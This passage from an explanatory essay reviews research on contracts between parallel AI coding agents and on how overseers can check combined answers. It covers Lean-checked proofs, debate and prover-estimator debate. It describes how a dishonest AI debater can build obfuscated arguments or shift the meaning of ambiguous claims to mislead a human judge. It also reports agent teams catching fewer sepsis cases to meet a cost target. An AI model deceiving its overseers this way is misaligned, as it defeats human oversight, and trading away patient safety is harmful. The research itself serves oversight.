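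About ten months after arguing against such systems, Cognition reported that a narrower class now works. Several agents can contribute ideas or criticism, but only one changes the code at a time. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement that the company has also begun to sell. One Devin divides a large task among others, each on its own virtual machine, then resolves the conflicts and combines the results. Because Cognition is selling a product, these reports are better evidence of which problems its engineers met than of how well they solved them.

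Factored reasoning already follows Cognition's rule about writing, because only the splitter assembles the conclusion. But whoever answers the subquestions still makes the implicit decisions that Yan worries about, and a splitter who receives only the answers may never see those decisions.

### Five missing contracts

Li and colleagues labelled only five of the 804 problems as a missing interface contract. One occurred when Kimi Code rebuilt python-fsutil, a Python package. The main agent assigned the code to some subagents and the tests to others, without fully describing the functions that both would use. One subagent wrote a file-permissions function that returns a whole number, but the subagent that wrote the tests expected text such as "755", a common code for who may read, change or run a file. Other tests assumed function signatures that didn't match the code. The first run of the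 combined program produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the code with the tests.

A contract that asked for "the permissions as a number" might not have been enough. 755 is in base eight, which is 493 in decimal, and a programmer could reasonably return either. One worked example in the contract would have settled both questions.

Missing contracts account for only five of the 804 problems, or about 0.6%, which counts against the idea that written contracts would prevent most failures of parallel work. The share may be so small partly because the other categories are so large. Workers in factored reasoning don't edit shared files, so they would avoid most of the 267 problems with shared files and environments. But even without those 267, missing contracts would be only five of 537. In tools like these, better control of time would probably help more than better descriptions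 of functions. Li and colleagues attribute 154 problems to main agents that used up their time or resources on too many subagents, and another 128 to subagents that stopped before finishing.

Contracts could still be important despite the low count, which includes only cases where a contract was missing. The subagents that worked on seqtk all received a shared interface. If main agents usually supply one, missing contracts will be rare however much contracts matter. They will also be rare if the parts seldom need to fit together closely, and the count is consistent with both explanations. Many of these runs also ran out of time, and if a run ends before anybody combines two parts, it can't reveal that they don't fit.

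The label is also much narrower than hidden coupling. The two subagents that used `/tmp/t1` relied on an assumption that no interface stated, but Li and colleagues count this as contamination of a shared environment. A sentence about who owned which file would have been enough to prevent many of the concurrent writes. Another 23 problems involved instructions that left out part of the task. For instance, nobody told the subagent in charge of one package's main file that it also had to make certain information available to users.

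ParallACT's 53% has a different denominator from Li and colleagues' figure. It is the share of failures that were disagreements over names, signatures and data, in tasks the researchers chose because they need a shared interface. ParallACT's agents also worked separately for different developers, whereas Li and colleagues' subagents had a main agent that knew the whole task and could repair a mismatch. Neither figure can replace an experiment that varies the contracts.

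## Do explicit contracts repair the failures?

In theory, more detailed interfaces should help workers who work separately, and complete interfaces should close the coordination gap. Chacón Sartori tested this in *The Specification Gap* (2026) with 51 Python classes. A class combines data with the functions that use it, called methods, so programmers who write different methods have to agree on how the data is stored. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote about half of a class's methods without seeing the other half, and a program joined the results. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class.

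The agents worked from one of four descriptions. The fullest explained every method, named the data structures it used and included worked examples. The second left out the examples. The third also simplified the explanations and left out the data structures and unusual cases. The fourth had only signatures. The table shows the average share of tests that passed.

| Description | One agent | Two agents | Gap (percentage points) |
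|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| Without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Simplified | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| Signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

The first prediction was correct, as the pair did better with each increase in detail, and the detail never became restrictive enough to do harm. The second prediction was wrong, because the gap between the pair and the single agent was about as large with the fullest description as with bare signatures. The added detail raised the pair's score by 34 points and the single agent's by 33, so it mostly made the task clearer for both. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, although its gap narrowed from 29.8 points to 25.5.

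### Agents with contradictory orders

Chacón Sartori deliberately made the two agents likely to disagree by telling one to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries. For a class that keeps student records, the first agent's code put the scores in a list and searched through it, while the second's looked them up in a dictionary. The combined class failed all 31 of its tests.

The full description of that class puts the students in a dictionary, but the first agent was told to use a list. If the agent uses a list, it violates the contract, and adding detail to the contract may not help. Some of the gap under full descriptions may come from this contradiction. The pair also had other disadvantages. The agents were assigned alternate methods, so closely related methods could go to different agents, and their settings made their output more random than the single agent's. Unlike the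 single agent, they couldn't see the constructor, the code that sets up the class's data.

In a further experiment on 50 classes, Chacón Sartori showed the constructor either to every agent or to none. Averaged over the four descriptions, the single agent scored 61.1% and the pair 41.2% without the constructor, a gap of about 20 points. With it, they scored 72.3% and 56.6%, a gap of about 16 points. Declaring the shared data therefore helped the pair more than the single agent and closed about a fifth of the gap. The effect is modest, but it is better evidence that contracts help workers coordinate than the gain from fuller descriptions, which helped the single agent just as much.

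Chacón Sartori argues that the planted preferences can't explain the remaining 16 points, since both agents had the same constructor and were told to keep it. But the agents still had their instructions about lists and dictionaries. There was no comparison pair without those instructions, so we can't tell how much of the gap the instructions caused.

A conventional program can find some of these clashes before anyone runs the code. Chacón Sartori's detector compares how the two agents' code stores and changes each piece of data. With bare signatures, 29 of the 30 classes it flagged went on to fail most of their tests. Flagging every class would have been right 84% of the time, though, because 43 of the 51 classes failed. The detector also misses clashes in which both agents use dictionaries but disagree about the keys.

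### Repairing the code afterwards

Chacón Sartori also tested whether a full description can repair code that agents have written badly. Two agents wrote their methods from bare signatures, and a third agent, the merger, tried to combine their code into a working class. When the merger had only the signatures, its classes passed 52.7% of their tests. When it had the full description, they passed 88.9%, about the same as the 88.3% for a single agent working alone. Adding a report from the conflict detector made no difference to a merger with bare signatures, and lowered the score of a merger with the full description to 82.3%. Chacón Sartori concludes that the full description is enough for recovery.

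However, a merger with the full description is very like a single agent with the same description, because it knows the whole task and can rewrite anything. Its scores also follow the single agent's at both levels of detail, since a single agent with bare signatures passed 55.8%. The two agents' code may have contributed little. In the published example, both agents named the class "Unknown", and one wrote a function for adding students that takes the wrong inputs. Classes made by joining the code passed no tests here, although the same procedure scored 24.6% in the main experiment. A merger with the full description but neither agent's code would have been a useful comparison.

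The equivalent in factored reasoning would be a splitter who receives conflicting subanswers and then works out the whole question alone. That may produce the right answer, but it gives up the advantage of splitting the question.

### Contracts that software enforces

Chacón Sartori's agents received their contracts once, and no program checked their code against them. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, built a system that enforces contracts while the agents work. AECP stands for "Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol". Agents can't send each other messages and must communicate through structured records, which the harness, the conventional program that runs the agents, can act on. It works as follows:

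1. A leader agent reads the description of the program, lists the modules and which of them depend on which, and assigns them to workers.
2. Each worker declares the interface of a module, including the names of its functions and what they take and return.
3. The harness turns the declaration into a stub, a placeholder file that other workers' code can already refer to. The functions in a stub have the right names and inputs, but they only report an error if somebody runs them.
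4. When a worker submits the finished module, the harness compares the code with the latest declaration, without running it, and rejects any mismatch it can prove. The worker then has to repair the code or revise the declaration.
5. Workers register the functions they use. If a declared function changes or disappears, the harness notifies everyone registered for it and doesn't let them finish until they have read the new version.

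Registration serves the same purpose as the "who must be told" field in a subquestion's contract. The fourth step checks form but not meaning. In the payroll program, it could reject an hours module that was supposed to return a number but returned text, but it would accept one that returned 7.30 for seven hours and thirty minutes. The workers also record useful findings, for example that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, and the harness shows each finding to whoever opens the related code.

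Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three collections of tasks in which agents write a program from a description. AECP's average score was 0.521, where 1 means passing every test. This was 10.6% higher than a single agent's score of 0.471, and 28.2% higher than the score of about 0.41 for a team that had the same plan but coordinated through free-form messages. AECP therefore more than closed the coordination gap between that team and the single agent, though it used 46% more tokens than the single agent.

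A single agent sometimes does as well as a team. With Claude Opus 4.8 on a collection of tasks called Doc2Repo, the single agent scored 0.71 and the AECP team scored 0.70. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6 on another collection, NL2Repo, the single agent scored highest on the easy tasks and slightly higher than AECP on the medium ones, while AECP scored highest on the hard ones. Xue and colleagues also let the leader choose the number of workers, and it chose only one for 39 of the 104 NL2Repo tasks. The score on these tasks was 0.82 with either one worker or three, but one worker took 46% less time.

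It is also unclear how much of AECP's advantage comes from contracts. Xue and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time but measured only token use at each step. Compared with a team whose workers had separate copies of the program, a shared workspace and shared findings reduced token use by 25.5%, and contracts reduced it by another 13.2%. There are no scores for the version without contracts, so the 28.2% is the combined effect of stubs, checks, notices, shared findings and the ban on messages. Contracts probably account for some of it, because free-form teams wasted a lot of work on mismatched interfaces. An AI model that labelled those teams' activity attributed 22.2% of their tokens to rewriting code after agents made incompatible decisions, for instance about signatures or data structures.

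That share makes interface problems look much more important than they do in Li and colleagues' count of five missing contracts among 804 coordination problems. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because Xue and colleagues' workers had to build closely connected modules from scratch, while many of Li and colleagues' tasks were small changes to existing programs.

### Interfaces that changed during the work

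With Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, the harness found at least one submission that violated a contract in 54% of the tasks. In 62%, an interface revision triggered a notice to workers who depended on that interface.

The violations show that agents often fail to follow interfaces they declared themselves. Without a check, the mismatches would have remained until somebody combined the modules, as the wrong units did on Mars Climate Orbiter. This supports the premise that somebody has to compare the work with the written interface.

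The revisions are a problem for the idea of settling interfaces in advance. Adding a function triggers no notice, so the notices in most tasks mean that somebody changed or removed something another worker had already registered to use. Parnas and Clements would have expected this, since they thought programmers discover many details only while writing the program.

But the 62% probably overstates how often a careful designer would have to change an interface. The leader was told to list most functions by name and not to guess how other code should call them, so the workers settled many details as they went along. A worker whose code fails the check can also revise the declaration to match the code, so some revisions may result from violations. And a task counts toward the 62% after a single revision, even though a program can have dozens of modules.

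Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026), in *Contract-Coding*, put more effort into the contract before anyone writes code. One agent turns a vague request into a document that lists the files, functions and types, and a second agent audits it and rejects any module description without enough detail. Workers then write the modules in parallel, each with the whole contract but none of the others' code. If *C* is the contract, *f* the code of one module and *R* the code of all the others, the method assumes that

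P(*f* | *R*, *C*) = P(*f* | *C*).

Relying on a contract assumes that a worker who has the contract would write the same code whether or not it could see the other modules. A complete contract would justify this assumption, but a hidden coupling can make it false, because the other modules could then contain something important that the contract omits.

Even this contract can change. Lin and colleagues expect the first draft to contain ambiguities, so agents can propose amendments, and an auditing program rejects code that departs from the contract without an amendment. Xue and colleagues point out that amendments take effect only after all the agents working at the same stage have finished. An agent can therefore complete a module that relies on the old version.

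Lin and colleagues tested the method on five programs, mostly small games. On the largest, with 15 to 25 files, its success rate was 47%, compared with 30% for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and 63% for Google's Gemini Studio. They suggest that Gemini Studio succeeds because a single model can process the whole program at once, and they attribute their own lower score partly to combining many connected files without feedback along the way. The three systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the contract.

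### Keeping linked files together

Another remedy is to leave the contract alone and move the boundaries. Co-Coder, the system that Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, assigns closely linked files to the same agent. It looks for a division with a low total cost

*T* = *W* + *αC*,

where *W* is the time taken by the longest chain of work that has to happen in order, *C* is the total coupling between files that different agents write, and *α* converts coupling into time.

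Suppose three files take five minutes each, and the second and third both depend on the first. One agent needs 15 minutes. If a second agent writes the third file, the two can work at the same time once the first file is ready, and *W* falls to 10 minutes. If the coupling between the first and third files adds two minutes, the total is 12 and splitting the work is worthwhile. If it adds eight, the total is 18 and one agent should write all three files.

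Co-Coder estimates coupling from the names that files share, such as functions that one file defines and another uses. It first sets aside files that a large share of the program depends on, because they would link nearly everything into one group. It then sorts most of the rest into closely connected groups. An agent can start on a file once the files it depends on are complete, so the agent can read their code.

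Yang and colleagues gave every method the same written interfaces, which list each file's functions, their inputs and the other files it needs. The table shows average results on 18 projects with the small model gpt-5-mini.

| Method | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's own agent teams | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
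| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

Since the interfaces were the same, they can't explain Co-Coder's advantage. The agents that each wrote one file had a contract and could message each other, but Yang and colleagues found that these agents' files often violated the contract's types. Co-Coder avoided many of these violations by having one agent write both sides of a closely coupled interface. Its advantage over the single agent was largest on projects with the most dependencies per file. However, Yang and colleagues changed the grouping and the order of work at the same time, so it isn't clear which helped more.

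The results also show a problem with judging contracts by the coordination gap, which measures the harm of splitting minus its benefits. Agents that each wrote one file passed slightly more tests than the single agent, so there was no gap, yet their files still didn't fit together. A small model may struggle to write a whole project alone, so splitting the project can help even while it causes mismatches. This could also explain AECP's lead over one agent. On a large task, a contract could therefore appear to close the gap while leaving many hidden couplings in place.

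### Putting the work in order

A splitter can also remove a dependency on unfinished work by changing the schedule. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a planner that keeps agents from editing the same files at the same time, and merges a changed interface before the code that uses it. In one test, an agent working on an invoice program replaces the field `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another agent writes code that adds up the invoices. Git merges the changes without a conflict, but the total is wrong or missing because the second agent's code uses the old field.

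Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 15 runs without coordination. It also failed all 15 when the second agent received only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. It succeeded in all 15 when the planner told the second agent exactly what the new field would be and merged the first agent's work before the second's. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs with the planner and in none without it.

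The exact description may account for most of the benefit, because the agent mainly lacked a fact. The same was true in STALE, where a short, correct message about the other patch usually prevented the failure. Muku changed the timing, the amount of detail and the merge order together, and didn't test a detailed warning that arrives late. Muku also entered by hand which files and interfaces each task would affect, so the planner had the dependency from the start, whereas a splitter would have to discover it.

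*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) adds tests to the schedule. A manager agent maps the dependencies between pieces of work and assigns each one only after everything it depends on is in the main program. Each worker has a separate copy of the files and must run the relevant tests and fix any failures before submitting. If a submission conflicts with the main program, the worker who made it must resolve the conflict.

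On writing Python libraries, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 53.1% with one agent to 59.1% with a manager and four workers. On reproducing the code of research papers, a manager and two workers raised the score from 57.2% to 63.3%. Working in parallel didn't save time. The library tasks took more than twice as long as with one agent and cost about four times as much, partly because the manager merged the work one piece at a time. Xue and colleagues ran a team modelled on this design, which scored about 0.48, barely more than the single agent's 0.471.

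Geng and Neubig also tested a written rule in place of separate copies. The workers shared one set of files, and the manager told them to stay out of each other's way. The library score fell from 59.1% to 56.1%, and the score for research papers fell from 63.3% to 55.5%, below that of one agent. A rule about who may edit what is a kind of contract, and it worked less well than separate copies, which kept workers from overwriting each other's files.

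The manager's choices mattered too. The team attempted one library twice, passing 8.7% of the tests the first time and 34.3% the second. In the first attempt, the manager assigned no one to a file that much of the library needed, an omission corrected in the second. No interface between the other files could have made up for that omission.

People who supervise coding agents seem to rely on separation more than on detailed contracts. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at one organisation who regularly run several agents at once. Eleven divided their work so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output, two kept their agents in different projects, and one accepted overlaps and resolved the conflicts later. One participant found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another. The sample is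 small and comes from one workplace, but it suggests that people who can choose their tasks will avoid close dependencies, though a splitter given a fixed question has less freedom to do so.

### A written goal for the whole team

A contract can also state what the combined program has to achieve. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a manager agent and eight coding agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27. Even if it made no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be

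(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager write a document of safety requirements before dividing the work and share it with every coder. They estimate that, across the models, the document raised the share of cases caught by 15 percentage points, though the benefit varied and was often small. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32. A single agent's share was 24 points higher than the ordinary team's. In a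 second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, neither the document nor the lead was reliable alone, and using both again worked best.

Teams with only the document were no more likely to test the whole program or to notice that it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious within their own modules. Teams with a safety lead more often tested the whole program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Those three changes together statistically account for about three quarters of the lead's benefit.

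The low scores reflect a choice between two goals, so they're a different kind of failure from a mismatched function, but they show a similar weakness in written contracts. A coder who checks only one module can't tell whether the whole program catches 95% of sepsis cases. In factored reasoning, only the splitter sees all the answers, so the splitter has to check whether the combined result meets the requirement or give another worker enough access to do so.

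## What explicit interfaces give someone who must check the work

Contracts can also help an overseer, the person who has to decide whether to trust the combined answer. An overseer can judge the whole by checking its parts if three conditions are true:

1. Each answer follows from its stated assumptions.
2. Each assumption is an accepted fact or something that another answer guarantees.
3. The overseer can put the answers in an order in which each relies only on earlier ones.

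The first answer in that order relies only on accepted facts, so it is true. The second relies only on accepted facts and the first answer, so it is also true. The same reasoning applies to each later answer, ending with the answer to the root question. This is the assume-guarantee rule applied repeatedly. The third condition excludes unsupported circles like the one between train frequency and ridership.

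### Forty-five checks

Suppose a question has 20 subquestions, the last of which combines the other answers, and the contracts declare 25 links, each an assumption in one contract that another answer should meet. The overseer makes 45 checks, one for each answer and each link, and a computer can search the links for circular dependencies. Without declared links, the overseer would have to look for conflicts in all 190 pairs of answers, and would still miss conflicts that appear only when three or more answers are combined. For example, if three workers each plan to use 40% of a bus depot's floor, any two of the plans fit but all three don't. Checking for such conflicts would mean looking at 1,140 groups of three answers, and there are more than a million groups of two or more.

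Forty-five checks still leave a lot of room for error. If each check is wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36%.

The chance of at least one wrong check would be 45% if the errors never coincided and 1% if they always did, though any error would then affect all 45 checks at once. A check that wrongly rejects a good answer does little harm, since it only wastes time. But bringing the 36% down to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per check.

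A single undeclared dependency can make the conclusion wrong even when all 45 checks pass. In the electric bus plan, no contract mentioned the depot's limited power supply, so an overseer could pass every answer and declared link and still approve buses that the city can't charge. The first condition is strictly false here, because the timetable follows only with a further assumption about the power supply. But people who read an argument in ordinary language easily fill such gaps without noticing, often with the worker's own assumption.

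### Lemmas as interfaces

Local checks work best in mathematics. A lemma is a statement that somebody proves separately for use in a larger proof. Jeremy Avigad's *Modularity in mathematics* (2017) describes the statement as the interface and the proof as the part that can stay hidden. For example, anyone can use Fermat's last theorem if they know what it states and that somebody has proved it. A function's signature provides much less than the statement of a proved lemma. Replacing one correct proof of a lemma with another never makes a later result false, so the proof can't cause a hidden coupling.

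Avigad notes that ordinary proofs leave much for the reader to fill in, so a human checker can overlook a missing assumption. A proof assistant such as Lean removes this problem because the program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check how an AI agent splits a theorem before other agents work on the parts. The first agent writes formal statements of the lemmas and has to prove that together they imply the theorem. Other agents then prove the lemmas in parallel or split them again in the same way. One of the resulting proofs has 108 separately verified intermediate claims. The first agent can check the combination before the lemmas are proved because it has already proposed the answers, and the other agents only have to prove them. It couldn't do this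 if it were still waiting for another agent to find an answer, such as a ridership figure.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker one lemma and prevents it from changing the lemma's statement or anyone else's work. The agents proved 258 lemmas and theorems from two research papers, and all 135 of the workers' accepted changes merged without a conflict. Lean also checked every change, so a broken proof couldn't go unnoticed in a clean merge. One worker found a gap in a published argument. The argument used a lower bound on every term in part of a sequence, but its assumptions allowed the second-last term to fall below that bound. The agents repaired the argument by weakening an earlier lemma.

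Even here, the splitter often failed to write the right interfaces in advance. In the longest run, the agents reopened one lemma in 10 rounds. When a change to a statement broke a finished proof, Lean detected it, and the agents replaced the proof with a placeholder and proved the lemma again. The agent that repaired statements also seemed to need the original paper. An earlier version of the system withheld the paper from that agent and ran for about 12 days without proving any target theorem, while the later version, which provided it, finished in about three. Zhang and colleagues also changed the rules for when a worker could give up, so access to the paper may not explain the whole difference.

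### Is it the right theorem?

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one people meant. A misstated intermediate lemma is often caught during the proof, because nobody can prove a false lemma, and one that is too weak won't imply the theorem above it. A lemma that is proved and implies the theorem above it is good enough for the proof, whatever its author intended. The root theorem has no theorem above it, so somebody has to read its statement and every definition it uses.

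*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set *K* reaches a maximum. A correct formal version requires *K* to contain at least one point, and then promises a point *y* in *K* such that

*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*) for every *x* in *K*.

A version that omits the first requirement is false for the empty set, so any attempt to prove it will fail. In a more dangerous version, the conclusion is only that for every *x* there is some *y* with *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*). This is true of any function, because *y* can be *x* itself, so Lean will accept the proof. In a pilot study with graduate-level analysis, 19% of an AI system's formal statements changed the meaning of the original in some way.

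The rate can be much higher. Chen and colleagues had their system translate 143 theorems from computer science papers into Lean, using two models. Lean accepted 97% and 99% of the translations as valid statements, but only 57% and 62% were both valid and faithful to the original meaning. Another AI model judged the meaning, so the lower figures are uncertain.

Definitions cause similar trouble. Lean gives an infinite sum of real numbers the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so one of Zhang and colleagues' upper bounds on a sum held even for sums that grow without end. The agents had to change the theorem to require the sum to converge. In another project, *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), an agent first wrote a rule of inference without its two side conditions. Lean accepted the definition, although the rule allowed invalid conclusions.

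Reading statements is still far less work than reading proofs. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 agents to turn a textbook of more than 500 pages into 130,000 lines of Lean in a week. They estimate that for a typical publication, formal proof reduces what people have to trust to a small checking program and a few dozen lines of definitions and final theorems.

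An overseer who wants to know whether a worker's *written argument* is right gets less help. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 when *x* ≥ −1.

The written proof incorrectly factored the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of one function to control *m* derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs *m* + 5. They don't claim the paper's lemma is false, only that Lean hasn't checked it.

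Such repairs also make a check less reliable on incorrect steps, where it matters most. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones, often because the software had silently corrected the student's mistake. An overseer who knew only the average error rate, about 3%, would overestimate the chance of catching a wrong step.

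### A wrong argument with no step that looks wrong

A proof checker examines every step, but a person who oversees ordinary reasoning usually can't. Debate is a proposal that would require less checking. Two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement to one small step, which a person judges. Researchers hoped that the honest debater would lead the judge to any flaw. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested this with people who debated physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

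Someone can defend a false claim *F* by choosing a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then claiming both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Together these imply *F*. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. An opponent who doesn't know whether *A* is true knows that one of the claims is wrong but can't tell which. After ten rounds of similar splitting, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

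The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being false, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Factored reasoning has the same weakness, because a splitter can include subquestions that the workers don't know how to answer. Better interfaces don't fix this. In the logical example, every dependency is declared, the links match and there is no circle, but one answer is false and a checker can't tell which one from the contracts.

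Contracts do help against some other tactics. Dishonest debaters sometimes made an ambiguous claim and chose its meaning later, once they knew which meaning helped them. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a claim. The opponent can then question the copy, which doesn't know what part of the argument is now in dispute. A contract that fixes the meaning of an answer in advance serves a similar purpose.

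Contracts can also require workers to report how their uncertainties are related. If an overseer gives each of the 1,024 steps a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false and treats the steps as independent, the argument seems to have a 37% chance of being sound, but its real chance is zero because exactly one step is false. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters give the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones were true.

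### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. A second, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim and each combination of subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and challenges its probability as too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction, and more if the estimator's error was large.

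Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, and assigns a 0% chance that all ten are true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims, the next error is about one point. The prover gains very little, even though the estimator has rejected the whole argument without locating its flaw.

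Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average gains small and needs not too much more computation than the prover. The computation required includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it doesn't provide a practical way to build one, and developers would have to hope that training finds it.

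An honest prover faces the opposite danger, that the estimator will defeat a correct argument by doubting many subclaims slightly. The protocol therefore needs a *stability* condition. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*,

the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*,

however the errors are related. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong. Choosing 10 of the 40 at random makes each one wrong with probability 1/4 and always removes the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority finding has at most a 4% chance. An argument that needs all of its 60 steps has a *ρ* of 60, and the same 1% could make it fail 60% of the time. The overseer's 45 checks are of this fragile kind.

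Without stability, an honest prover may lose with a correct argument, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win with a wrong argument. This is the safer way to fail, but it leaves some questions unanswerable even when both systems know the answer. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which invalidated the main theorem's proof. Three additional authors found and corrected the mistake.

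Contracts can help an overseer judge stability, because they show how the conclusion depends on each answer. They can also improve the estimate of *ε*. If all 60 drug studies relied on the same laboratory test, and that test has a 20% chance of being faulty, then an *ε* of 1% is far too low for any of them. A contract that lists each study's methods would reveal the shared test. If nobody lists it, the overseer will use the 1% estimate and calculate a falsely reassuring 4%.

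Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might eventually prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on much uncertain evidence. A transit plan that depends on 20 answers fits neither method well, because the answers are forecasts that nobody can prove and any wrong one can overturn the plan.
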